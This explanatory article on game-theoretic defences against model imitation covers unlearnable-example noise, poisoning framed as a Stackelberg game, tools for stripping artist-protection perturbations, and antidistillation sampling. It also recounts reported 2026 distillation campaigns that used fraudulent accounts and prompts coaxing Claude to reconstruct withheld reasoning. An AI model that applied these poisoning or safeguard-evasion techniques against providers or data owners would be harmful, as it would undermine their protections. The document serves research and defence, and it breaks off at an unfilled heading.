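# Game-theoretic models of protecting data and model outputs from imitation

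## Data providers, imitators and the games between them

People who publish data and companies that sell access to artificial intelligence models want others to use what they release, but they usually do not want a competitor to train a model on it. An illustrator posts pictures to attract viewers and perhaps commissions, and a company with a language model sells answers for customers to use. Anyone who wants to build a substitute can obtain the same pictures and answers. Computer scientists have studied whether the owner can alter the material so that it remains useful to people but is no longer useful for training. Some of them model the contest as a mathematical game, in which two players with opposed aims each choose based on what the other may do.

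A provider releases data or model outputs, and an imitator trains on them without permission. A provider of published data releases a fixed collection to everyone at once, and can alter it only slightly before viewers object. One approach produces "unlearnable examples", items with small alterations meant to make any model trained on them perform badly on clean data. A provider of model outputs has more options, since it can change its model quickly, close an account, or give two customers different answers. But its imitator chooses the questions, whereas someone who downloads a published collection gets only what the provider chose to release.

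The word "attacker" refers to different parties in different research papers. Work on unlearnable examples grew out of work on data poisoning, so there the attacker is the data owner, even when the owner is "poisoning" their own pictures. In papers on language models, the attacker is the imitator.

### How one model learns from another

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described it in 2015 as a way to compress a large model into a small one. In their version, the student is trained on the teacher's full set of probabilities, which carry more information than a single label. If the teacher rates a photograph as 90 per cent dog, 9 per cent wolf and 1 per cent lorry, the student also learns that dogs resemble wolves.

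A rival who buys access to a language model usually gets only text, and the procedure is simpler. The rival collects prompts, sends them to the teacher, saves the replies and fine-tunes the student on the prompt-reply pairs. At each point in a saved reply, training raises the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next word or word fragment.

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. A student model that sees the trace can learn how to solve a problem as well as what the answer is. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) includes a school arithmetic problem about a man who drives 37,000 miles every four months for nine years. The answer is 999,000 miles. A student that sees only this number has to work out the method itself. The trace shows that a year has three four-month periods, so the man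 drives 111,000 miles a year, and that multiplying this by nine gives the total.

A provider could prevent imitation by releasing no outputs, but it would then have nothing to sell. Allouah and colleagues start from this conflict, in which the outputs that make a model more useful can also make it easier to imitate. For example, a customer needs to see some of the model's working to check an answer, and a programmer who lets a model operate other software needs to see what it did.

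So providers close parts of the interface and leave the rest open. OpenAI shows summaries of its o-series models' reasoning instead of the raw text (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*). Many providers have also restricted access to word-by-word probabilities, because these helped outsiders extract information about the model. Starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic no longer lets customers write the opening words of the model's reply. Honest customers used each of these features too, and providers still have to supply the answers themselves.

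### The campaigns reported in 2026

The dispute over model outputs became diplomatic in 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges. By Anthropic's account, DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which yields a reasoning trace even where the provider withholds the original. In a letter of June 10, described in Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba. On September 8, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency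 (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, AA26-251A. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, dated the campaigns from late 2024, and said that they ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, The Next Web reported. Moonshot had already answered part of the charge on July 21, when its head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, denied rumours that its Kimi K3 model was a distilled copy and credited the model's gains to an original architecture, as reported by 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. The advisory nonetheless alleges that K3 drew on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to a hostile commentary on the Chinese site Ifeng by 刘 (2026), *三大美国情报机构围剿中国AI，外交部商务部接连回击*.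 刘 objects that the agencies offered nothing an independent party could check. The objection has some force, because Anthropic says it traced the accounts with high confidence but relied on its own records of network addresses and request metadata. China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and said that some US firms had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

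Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. Anthropic calls it "widely used and legitimate". Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* notes that leading developers use or authorise it, for instance to make smaller versions of their flagship models. The ministry in Beijing describes it as a neutral technical means. The American complaint concerns how the companies got the outputs and what they used them for. As quoted in ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), the advisory refers to unauthorised access and breaches of the providers' terms of use.

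Most of the providers' countermeasures apply to accounts, such as request limits, identity checks and software that looks for coordinated traffic. Others mark the text statistically so that the provider can later recognise a model that learned from it. A newer group changes the content of the answers, so the provider starts to play against the imitator's training method. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that would make Claude's outputs less effective for illicit distillation without degrading the service for legitimate customers. The September advisory suggests that providers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objected that ordinary customers wrongly flagged as distillers would then get worse answers and have no way to know.

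### Measuring how much a defence changes

A provider that alters its answers needs some measure of how far it has gone. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the same set of possible outputs. For distributions P and Q,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y} P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

where y runs over the possible outputs. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when P and Q agree everywhere and positive otherwise.

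Suppose an undefended model answers a prompt with a full worked solution 90 per cent of the time and with a bare result 10 per cent of the time. To deter imitation, the provider changes the model to give each kind of answer half the time. Let P be the released behaviour and Q the original. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.37, so the order matters. Allouah and colleagues put the released distribution first because this order penalises a defence for producing outputs that are unlikely under the original model. If the released model sometimes gave an answer that the original never gives, the divergence would be infinite.

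The same property suits the imitator, which can discard some of the outputs it collected and give others more weight but cannot train on outputs it never received. Allouah and colleagues therefore set limits, in nats, on how far the provider can move from its original model and how far the imitator's reweighted data can move from what the provider released. The measure is an imperfect stand-in for quality because it reflects how often answers change but not how much a change hurts the reader, so a rare but disastrous error can add very few nats.

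### Who moves first

In game theory, a player's best response is the choice that serves them best given what the other player has done. A small table with invented figures shows how much the outcome can depend on which player gets to make a best response. Each figure is the percentage accuracy of the imitator's model on some test, so the provider wants it low and the imitator wants it high.

| | Training method 1 | Training method 2 |
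|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 30 | 60 |
| Defence B | 55 | 40 |

Suppose the provider chooses first and the imitator sees the choice. If the provider picks A, the imitator's best response is method 2, which gives it a payoff of 60. If the provider picks B, the best response is method 1, which gives 55. A provider that anticipates these responses picks B and holds the imitator to 55. A game in which one player commits and the other sees the commitment before choosing is called a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The 55 is this game's minimax value, the lowest payoff to which the first player can hold an opponent who responds as well as possible.

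Suppose instead that the imitator has to commit first. If it chooses method 1, the provider responds with A and the imitator gets 30. If it chooses method 2, the provider responds with B and the imitator gets 40. The imitator therefore chooses method 2, and gets 15 points less than when it moved second, even though the available defences and training methods are the same.

If both choose in secret, neither has a safe fixed choice, because an opponent who guessed it could exploit it. Each does better to randomise, or play a mixed strategy. If the provider uses defence A one time in three, the imitator averages about 46.7 with either method (30 × 1/3 + 55 × 2/3 with method 1, and 60 × 1/3 + 40 × 2/3 with method 2), so it gains nothing by preferring one. The imitator can guarantee itself the same average by using method 1 four times in nine. This average lies between the results of the two open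 games, and neither player can improve on it alone.

When a provider releases a dataset, the imitator usually moves second. It has its own copy of the pictures, which the provider cannot recall. It doesn't need to know which defence was used, because it can train with method 1 and then method 2 and keep the better model. Choosing the defence at random before publication does not help the provider, because the imitator responds to whichever defence was published. A provider that chose A one time in three would concede 60 when it drew A and 55 when it drew B, an average of 56.7, which is worse than the 55 it would concede by always publishing B. Applying A to some items and B to the rest would be a third defence, with its own row in the table.

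Sellers of model outputs are at less of a disadvantage than publishers of datasets, because they can keep adapting. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Imitators can adapt too. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But sellers can't change the answers an imitator has already collected, just as publishers can't change a dataset that has already been copied. Libon and colleagues count only prompts and queries as costs to the imitator, and treat everything it does afterwards on its own computers, from filtering to repeated training, as free. In Allouah and colleagues' distillation game, the provider likewise commits first and the imitator responds.

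The order of moves also determines how informative a test of a defence is. Libon and colleagues found that most published tests assume a passive imitator, which sends each prompt once and trains on all the replies, unfiltered and equally weighted. An adaptive imitator responds to the defence, for example by dropping damaged replies, giving more weight to useful ones or asking again. If method 1 in the table is the passive method, a researcher who tests only against it will report 30 for defence A and 55 for defence B, and recommend A. But an imitator free to choose its method gets 60 from A and 55 from B, so A is the worse defence. Libon and colleagues point out that in neighbouring fields, some defences that had held up against fixed opponents, including the alterations artists apply to protect their work, later failed against adaptive ones.

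## The case that published data can be made useless for training

The most hopeful view is that a provider can alter published data too slightly for anyone to notice and still ruin any model trained on it. Nearly all the evidence comes from images. An image consists of thousands of numbers, and people do not notice if every one changes slightly. A model that relied on those changes instead of on shapes and colours would do well on the altered training images and badly on ordinary photographs.

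### Noise that leaves nothing to learn

When a model trains on labelled pictures, it guesses a label, the training program measures the error, and the program adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to reduce that error. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, reasoned that a picture whose error was already near zero would cause almost no adjustment. For each picture x with label y, they looked for a small change δ that makes the label easy to guess:

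$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

f is a model with weights θ, L is its error, or loss, and ε caps the change to any single colour value. Huang and colleagues set ε at 8/255, so a colour value on the usual 0 to 255 scale can change by at most eight. Both operations in the formula are minimisations, so the noise makes training easier. The harm appears later, when the model is given pictures without the noise. The researchers computed the noise δ by alternating between a few steps of training and a round of adjusting δ, until the model made few errors on the altered pictures.

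They tested this "error-minimising noise" on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ResNet-18, a common image network, labelled 94.77 per cent of the clean test pictures correctly after normal training. Its accuracy fell to 19.93 per cent when each training picture carried its own noise, and to 16.42 per cent when all pictures of a class shared one pattern, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Although they had computed the noise with ResNet-18, the individual noise also reduced the accuracy of three other networks to between 19 and 29 per cent.

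In the same tests, noise designed to maximise the error on each picture did not stop the network from learning. But *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) shows that a version of this approach works when the changes are aimed at particular wrong classes. On photographs of faces, this version cut a model's accuracy on the protected people to 8 per cent, half the accuracy under error-minimising noise.

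### Poisoning as a game

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, treated a related problem as a Stackelberg game. Their first mover is a saboteur who slips extra pictures into someone else's training data. The second mover trains on the mixture:

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(D_v, w_*)\quad\text{where}\quad w_*\in\arg\min_{w} L(D_{tr}\cup D_p,\,w)$$

The saboteur chooses the poison D_p to raise the error on clean held-out images D_v. The trainer chooses the weights w that best fit its original data D_tr plus the poison. Without D_tr, the same formula describes a provider who alters everything it publishes.

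Effective poison is hard to design because it affects the model's performance on clean images only through the weights the trainer ends up with. Lu and colleagues therefore calculated how those weights would shift if the poison changed slightly, and adjusted the poison accordingly. Poison equal to 3 per cent of the training data lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.54 percentage points, while the same amount of error-minimising noise lowered it by 0.19 points.

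Lu and colleagues also reversed the order of moves. On a collection of handwritten digits, the poison lowered one network's accuracy by 1.11 points when the saboteur moved first and by 0.47 when the trainer did. Moving second was better in the invented table in the previous section, but the players there had directly opposed aims, whereas the trainer here only fits whatever data it receives. A saboteur who can predict how the trainer will fit the data can probably exploit that. A provider who publishes first also relies on being able to predict this.

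### The unlearnable example game

Liu, Wang and Gao (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator*, turned the provider's problem into a game with a proof that it has an equilibrium. The provider holds a finite set S of labelled pictures, drawn from some wider distribution D. It adds to each picture a change A(x, y), in which no colour value moves by more than ε. The imitator receives only the altered set and chooses weights θ. Each player has a "payoff" that it tries to make as small as possible, so the payoffs are really costs. The imitator's is its average training loss on the altered pictures:

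$$J_c(A,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\big[L_c(x+A(x,y),\,y;\,\theta)\big]$$

Training rarely finds the very best weights, so Liu and colleagues accept any response within a small margin η of the best:

$$BR_\eta(A)=\Big\{\theta:\; J_c(A,\theta)<\inf_{\theta'}J_c(A,\theta')+\eta\Big\}$$

The provider's cost depends on how the imitator's model does on clean pictures, with a loss L_a that may differ from the training loss:

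$$J_a(A)=\sup_{\theta\in BR_\eta(A)}\Big\{-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L_a(x,y;\,\theta)\big]\Big\}$$

The minus sign means that the provider does better when the imitator's clean error is higher. The supremum matters when several responses are nearly tied. Two networks may fit the altered pictures almost equally well, while one classifies 15 per cent of clean photographs correctly and the other 60 per cent. The supremum takes the worst case for the provider, which here is the network with 60 per cent accuracy. A Stackelberg equilibrium is an alteration that makes this worst case as mild as possible, together with any near-best response to it.

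Liu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if the set of possible weights is compact (closed and bounded) and both losses are continuous. The first condition holds, for example, when every weight lies between −E and E. The second means that a tiny change in a picture or a weight never makes a loss jump.

The set of permitted alterations is also compact, since there are finitely many colour values and each moves by at most ε. Some sequence of these alterations brings the provider's objective, which it wants to minimise, towards its lowest possible level. By compactness, a subsequence converges to a permitted alteration A*. The proof must then rule out a sudden rise in the objective at A*, which would let the provider get arbitrarily close to the best result without reaching it.

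Continuity and the margin η together rule this out. If some weights fit the pictures strictly within η of the best when the alteration is A*, they also do so for every alteration close enough to A*, because both sides of the inequality change continuously. Any response that could hurt the provider at A* was therefore already available to the imitator just before the limit, so the cost at A* can't be higher than the costs leading up to it. Without the margin, the argument fails, because a network that does well on clean pictures could fit slightly worse than the best all along the sequence, which would exclude it from the imitator's responses, and then tie for best exactly at A*.

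The theorem shows that a best alteration exists, but not that it protects the data. If ε is zero, for example, the game still has an equilibrium, but the provider can only publish the originals and the imitator trains as usual.

### Computing the noise

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It has no upper limit, so a program that tries to maximise the imitator's cross-entropy on clean pictures has no natural stopping point. Liu and colleagues replaced it, on the provider's side only, with a surrogate loss:

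$$L_{sur}(x,y;\theta)=-\max_{k\neq y}L_{ce}(x,k;\,\theta)$$

where k runs over the wrong labels. This is the logarithm of the smallest probability that the model gives to any wrong label. With K labels, that probability cannot exceed 1/(K − 1), so the surrogate cannot exceed −ln(K − 1), or about −2.20 for ten classes. It reaches this ceiling when the model gives the correct label no probability at all and divides everything evenly among the other nine.

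A high surrogate loss guarantees a high cross-entropy. If each of nine wrong labels gets a probability of at least 0.11, for instance, the correct one gets at most 0.01. But a high cross-entropy does not guarantee a high surrogate loss. A model that classified every dog as a cat with near certainty would be useless on dogs and have a high cross-entropy, but its surrogate loss would be very low because the other wrong labels would get almost no probability. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the two losses equivalent for solving the game. They have a better practical case for the surrogate, since with cross-entropy the gradients, which set the size of each adjustment, were about a hundred times larger and diverged, and capping them did not stabilize the training.

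They trained a second network, a generator, to produce the noise for any given picture, rather than working it out separately for each one. The generator's last layer keeps the noise within ε. In each round, the program first trains a copy of the current classifier for ten steps on the altered pictures, to estimate how well an imitator could fit them. It then measures the gap between the copy's loss and the current classifier's. It changes the classifier to do worse on clean pictures while keeping this gap small, and changes the generator to narrow the gap. In effect, the program searches for a classifier that fails on clean pictures and for noise that makes this classifier close to the best fit for the altered ones.

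This procedure differs from the theorem in that the program picks the classifier as well as the noise, so it settles ties in the provider's favour. A real imitator may learn different weights that fit the altered pictures just as well and do better on clean ones.

When Liu and colleagues added noise to every training picture in CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's accuracy on clean pictures fell from 92.36 to 13.25 per cent. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it fell from 70.59 to 8.35 per cent. Accuracy stayed low throughout training, whereas with all the rival methods it peaked early, and an imitator could keep that higher accuracy by stopping training in time. The noise also worked against other networks, and all five that they tried scored between 12.97 and 14.68 per cent on CIFAR-10.

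A generator can also protect pictures that were not available when it was trained. Liu and colleagues trained one on only 60 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, then applied it to all of them. A model trained on the protected pictures still reached only about 20 per cent accuracy. A provider could therefore protect new pictures as they arrive without retraining the generator. But every training picture in this experiment carried noise, so it did not test what happens when an imitator mixes protected pictures with unprotected ones.

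### How powerful is the "most powerful" poison?

Liu and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium gives the "most powerful" poison, because it leaves the imitator with the lowest test accuracy. They prove this for a loss that counts right and wrong answers. With that loss, the provider is minimising the clean accuracy of the best network among the near-best responses, so the equilibrium makes that accuracy as low as possible by definition.

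The claim is therefore true for a fixed set of networks, a stated loss and an imitator that follows a known training rule. But an imitator wants a model that works on ordinary photographs, and low loss on the altered pictures is only a means to that. If it suspects that the pictures contain added noise, it can train differently. A provider that wanted to limit the imitator's performance under every possible training method would face a different and harder game.

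It is also unclear whether the program finds the equilibrium. In the basic comparison on CIFAR-10, the older error-minimising noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 10.16 per cent, while the noise from the game reduced it only to 13.25 per cent. Either the search stopped before reaching the equilibrium, or the noise that is best for the surrogate loss does not give the lowest accuracy.

### Imitators that train differently

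Adversarial training is the best-studied change of method. For each picture, the imitator finds the small change μ that would raise the loss most, and trains on the picture with that change added:

$$L_{adv}(x,y;\theta)=\max_{\|\mu\|_\infty\le\epsilon_d}L_{ce}(x+\mu,\,y;\,\theta)$$

where the radius ε_d limits the change. A model trained like this has to rely on features that survive small disturbances, and a provider's faint noise usually does not. Huang and colleagues found that adversarial training brought accuracy on their protected CIFAR-10 pictures back up to about 79 per cent.

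Fu, He and colleagues (2022) explained the failure in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*. Error-minimising noise makes the loss low at the altered picture, but the loss can still be high for slightly different pictures, which an adversarial imitator trains on. Their noise keeps the loss low even after the imitator's worst-case change to the picture, which adds a third level to the optimisation. Liu and colleagues get a similar defence from their game by replacing the imitator's loss L_c with an adversarial loss. This loss is also continuous, so the existence proof still applies.

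The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that Liu and colleagues measured for ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images. In all the rows for protected data, the provider could change each colour value by up to 8/255.

| Training pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial, radius 2/255 | Adversarial, radius 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 92.36 | 92.41 | 89.82 |
| Noise from the basic game | 13.25 | 22.55 | 76.96 |
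| Noise from the game with adversarial training at 4/255 | 17.86 | 21.19 | 52.79 |
| Noise from Fu and colleagues, designed for 4/255 | 26.15 | 30.90 | 44.91 |

When the imitator uses adversarial training with a radius of 4/255, the noise from the basic game loses most of its effect. Noise designed for that radius holds up better, and Fu and colleagues' version is more effective than the matching game's. But the imitator picks its radius after the provider has published, and Liu and colleagues report that their algorithm does not converge well for larger radii. Adversarial training at 4/255 also lowered accuracy on unprotected pictures by about two and a half points, so an imitator would not use it without some reason to expect noise.

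### Mixing protected and clean data

A provider rarely controls everything that an imitator trains on. Huang and colleagues protected a random part of CIFAR-10 and left the rest clean. They trained one network on the mixture and another on the clean part alone. These are their results with individual noise for each picture, in per cent:

| Share of pictures protected | Trained on the mixture | Trained on the clean part only |
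|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.38 | 93.75 |
| 40% | 93.10 | 92.56 |
| 60% | 91.90 | 89.77 |
| 80% | 86.85 | 84.30 |
| 100% | 19.93 | – |

The imitator's model still worked well when 80 per cent of the pictures carried noise, so noise cannot ruin a model trained on the data unless nearly all of the data is protected. The noise did better at the more modest aim of making the protected pictures less useful, removing about three quarters of the accuracy they would have added. Adding them to the clean pictures raised accuracy by 2.55 points, whereas adding the same pictures unaltered would have raised it by 10.65 points, to 94.95 per cent.

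A provider who owns a whole class of pictures can get more protection than that. Huang and colleagues protected all the photographs of 50 people in a face collection that included 10,525 others. A model trained on the collection recognised the 50 only 16 per cent of the time, against 86 per cent for everyone else. But it could still judge well whether two photographs showed the same person, even for the 50, because it had learned to compare faces from the unprotected photographs of other people.

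Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, tried to make protected pictures harmful in a mixture as well. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[1-\max_c\, p(y=c\mid x)\Big]$$

The Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve, is above zero when the same picture could plausibly belong to more than one class. Zhang and colleagues estimate it by comparing each picture's label with those of similar pictures, and then alter the pictures slightly so that the classes overlap more. They tested the method on a version of CIFAR-10 in which half the pictures were clean. A model trained on the clean half alone reached 91.16 per cent accuracy. Adding pictures protected by earlier methods raised this to 92.51 per cent, while adding pictures protected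 by their method lowered it to 69.68 per cent.

This is the best answer so far to the problem of dilution, but its guarantee is narrow. With small enough steps, the estimated Bayes error provably does not fall. This applies only to the altered pictures, and the imitator will use its model on unaltered ones. An imitator that could identify and drop the protected half would also be back at 91.16 per cent.

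Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, aimed at a firmer guarantee, an upper limit on the imitator's clean accuracy. The provider trains a stand-in network on the protected pictures, makes a thousand copies with random changes to the weights, and measures each copy on clean pictures. To cover networks further away, it then reads off a stricter quantile than the one it wants to guarantee:

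$$\bar q=\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\Big)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ is the size of the random changes, and η is how far the centre of the random draws may move from the stand-in, not the margin in Liu and colleagues' game. With q = 0.9, η = 1 and σ = 0.8, the provider takes the accuracy that about 99.4 per cent of the copies do not exceed. Wang and colleagues used this method to certify a limit of 13.72 per cent on CIFAR-10, for noise designed to keep the limit low.

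The limit holds with 90 per cent probability for weights drawn at random near the stand-in's. An imitator searches for good weights instead of drawing them at random, and its search need not stay near the stand-in. Using clean pictures amounting to 5 to 10 per cent of the training set, Wang and colleagues raised the accuracy of a network trained on the older error-minimising noise from about 10 per cent to nearly 80. Their own noise resisted a similar attempt with 20 per cent clean pictures, as long as the weights stayed close to where they started. But an imitator with that many clean pictures could ignore the protected ones. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, training on a clean fifth of CIFAR-10 alone gave 84.30 per cent accuracy.

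### Protection that has to last

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, object that a game played once leaves out time. Their game runs in rounds, because people keep posting photographs and companies keep collecting them and retraining. If an imitator finds a method in round ten that defeats the noise used in the first five rounds, it can train on the photographs from those rounds and ignore all later ones. Adding new noise to later photographs does not protect the people in the earlier ones, because their faces change slowly. The provider's noise therefore has to work against both current and future training methods.

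Researchers tested Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that people had used to protect their own photographs. An ordinary face recognition model misidentified protected people 55 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for others. After the researchers retrained the model on public photographs altered with the same tools, its error rate for protected people fell to the average for everyone. A separate detector spotted altered photographs with 99.8 per cent precision and recall.

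An imitator could also wait for a better recognition model. Fawkes appeared in July 2020, and people had downloaded it 500,000 times by April 2021. A model published in March 2021 resisted both the original version and the major update released that April. People who switched to the update gained little from it. When half of a person's photographs carried the old noise and half the new, even the model that the update targeted failed only 6 per cent of the time. A single unprotected photograph could also undo much of the protection, and many people had posted unprotected ones before any such tool existed.

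A tool that added noise to each person's photographs in a secret, random way might stop imitators from training on copies of that noise. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues consider designing such a tool an open problem, and note that it would not stop an imitator from waiting. They conclude that people need legislation instead. Their argument is strongest for faces, because a model trained on photographs of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30. Waiting would be less useful to an imitator if the data went out of date quickly.

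Artists use similar tools to stop people from fine-tuning image generators to copy their style. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these tools, Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of ten artists. For each artist, the researchers fine-tuned one generator on 18 protected pictures and another on the unprotected originals. Paid raters then compared the results for style and quality. Raters would prefer the imitation made from protected pictures about half the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

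Before Hönig and colleagues tried to remove Glaze's protection, raters already preferred imitations trained on protected pictures to those trained on unprotected ones 30 per cent of the time. The original evaluation of Glaze implied at most 10 per cent. The two teams used slightly different fine-tuning programs, which was probably enough to weaken the protection. When Hönig and colleagues first cleaned the pictures with ordinary image-processing tools, the median rate rose above 40 per cent for all three protections they tested. Those tools were available before the protections came out, so an imitator would not have had to wait for them.

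Results varied widely between artists. The raters were not artists, because most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to take part. The cleaning worked about as well for living artists as for famous dead ones, whose work the generator had already been trained on. Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which protects against the specific methods in the study. Artists can use it for new work, but it cannot protect pictures that imitators have already saved.

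## The case that model outputs can inform readers and mislead imitators

A model can reorder the steps of an answer, change the wording or check the result twice, and the reader may not care which version arrives. This leaves more room for changes than there is in a photograph, which viewers expect to look the same after it is altered. If some versions of an answer teach a student model less than others, the provider can send those without losing customers. Researchers who defend this view therefore look for a way to predict, before an answer is sent, how much it would help a student model they cannot observe.

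The idea comes from work on image classifiers, which providers often sell through an interface that returns a probability for every class. According to *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), the "prediction poisoning" introduced by Orekondy and colleagues changes these probabilities so that the imitator's training step deviates as far as possible from the step the true ones would have caused. Gradient redirection, which Mazeika and colleagues presented in *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022), steers the step in a direction that the provider picks. An imitator can avoid both defences by ignoring the probabilities and training on the most likely class alone. *MISLEADER* (2025), by Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, tested both defences on CIFAR-10. When the imitator used the full probabilities, prediction poisoning lowered the copy's accuracy from 87.36 to 78.06 per cent, and gradient redirection lowered it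 to 79.33. When the imitator used only the top class, accuracy fell only from 84.67 per cent to 84.06 and 84.28 respectively. Customers of a language model usually see only the words it produces, so a defence for text has to work through those words.

### Choosing tokens that set a student back

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program draws one. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method, ADS, that changes these probabilities so that the chosen tokens are bad for a student model to train on.

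Since the provider does not know the student, it uses a proxy student, a small model of its own with weights θ_P. It also picks a task that it wants to protect, such as a set of mathematics problems, and measures the proxy's loss on that task, ℓ(θ_P). Suppose that an imitator trained the proxy on a single token v following the text x. One gradient step of size η makes v more likely and moves the weights to

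$$\theta_P^{+}=\theta_P+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_P}\log p(v\mid x;\theta_P)$$

The harm from this token is the resulting change in the task loss:

$$\Delta(v\mid x)=\ell(\theta_P^{+})-\ell(\theta_P)$$

If Δ is positive, training on v makes the proxy worse at the task. The provider adds this score to the teacher's own log-probabilities and draws the next token from

$$q(v\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p(v\mid x;\theta_T)+\lambda\,\Delta(v\mid x)\Big)$$

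Here θ_T is the teacher's weights, Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and the temperature τ controls how random the draw is. The strength λ determines how much the score counts, and when λ is zero the teacher behaves as usual. Reweighting a distribution by the exponential of a score is called an exponential tilt.

Suppose the teacher, at a temperature of one, would open its next sentence with "So" 60 per cent of the time and "Then" 40 per cent of the time. If λΔ is 0.5 higher for "Then", its share rises to about 52 per cent. A token that began at one in a thousand would remain rare after the same increase. Small tilts therefore mostly shift probability among tokens that the teacher might have written anyway, but a large enough tilt can make almost any token likely.

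Computing Δ directly would be far too slow. The program would need a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary and would have to measure the task loss again after each one, all to write a single word. Savani and colleagues get round this in two steps. For a small η, the change in loss is nearly proportional to η:

$$\lim_{\eta\to 0}\frac{\Delta(v\mid x)}{\eta}=\big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta_P),\;\nabla_{\theta_P}\log p(v\mid x;\theta_P)\big\rangle$$

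This inner product is positive when a change that makes the token more likely also tends to raise the task loss. Its first gradient does not depend on the token, so the provider can compute it once and store it. The same inner product also gives the rate at which the token's log-probability changes as the weights move along ∇ℓ. The provider can therefore estimate it by moving the weights a small distance ε in that direction:

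$$\widehat{\Delta}(v\mid x)=\frac{\log p(v\mid x;\,\theta_P+\varepsilon\nabla\ell(\theta_P))-\log p(v\mid x;\,\theta_P)}{\varepsilon}$$

Because ∇ℓ points towards higher loss, the proxy with shifted weights is slightly worse at the task. The provider runs the original and shifted proxies on the text so far and favours tokens to which the shifted one gives more probability than the original does. Two passes through a small model are enough to score the whole vocabulary.

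The derivation covers one token and one tiny training step. A real student starts from different weights and takes many steps on whole traces, so only an experiment can show whether the harm accumulates. Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the teacher, a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student, so the proxy and student came from different families. They tested on GSM8K, which has school arithmetic problems, and MATH, which has harder ones. For comparison, they raised the teacher's temperature, which also spoils traces by making them more random.

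At the same teacher accuracy, students trained on traces from antidistillation sampling (ADS) did much worse than students trained on traces sampled at high temperature. ADS could push the student below its accuracy before distillation while the teacher still got 70 per cent of the answers right. Raising the temperature alone did this only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20 per cent. These results assume a passive imitator that trains on the traces without filtering or changing them.

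The published examples raise doubt about whether the 70 per cent accuracy figure reflects usable reasoning. At a strength that left the teacher with 82.0 per cent accuracy on arithmetic, a trace about a girl saving for a wallet was readable apart from small slips and a stray reference to "Stingy Betty". At 70.8 per cent, a trace about a painter's sales began with "XML-Rpc" and repetitions of the word "fiber", followed by an apology for being unable to help with sales calculations. The teacher still solved the problem correctly after the reasoning ended, so its answer counted as right. A customer could have checked the working from that solution, but not from the reasoning trace. At 28.4 per cent, much of the trace consisted of jumbled English and Chinese fragments.

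### Training the teacher against a student

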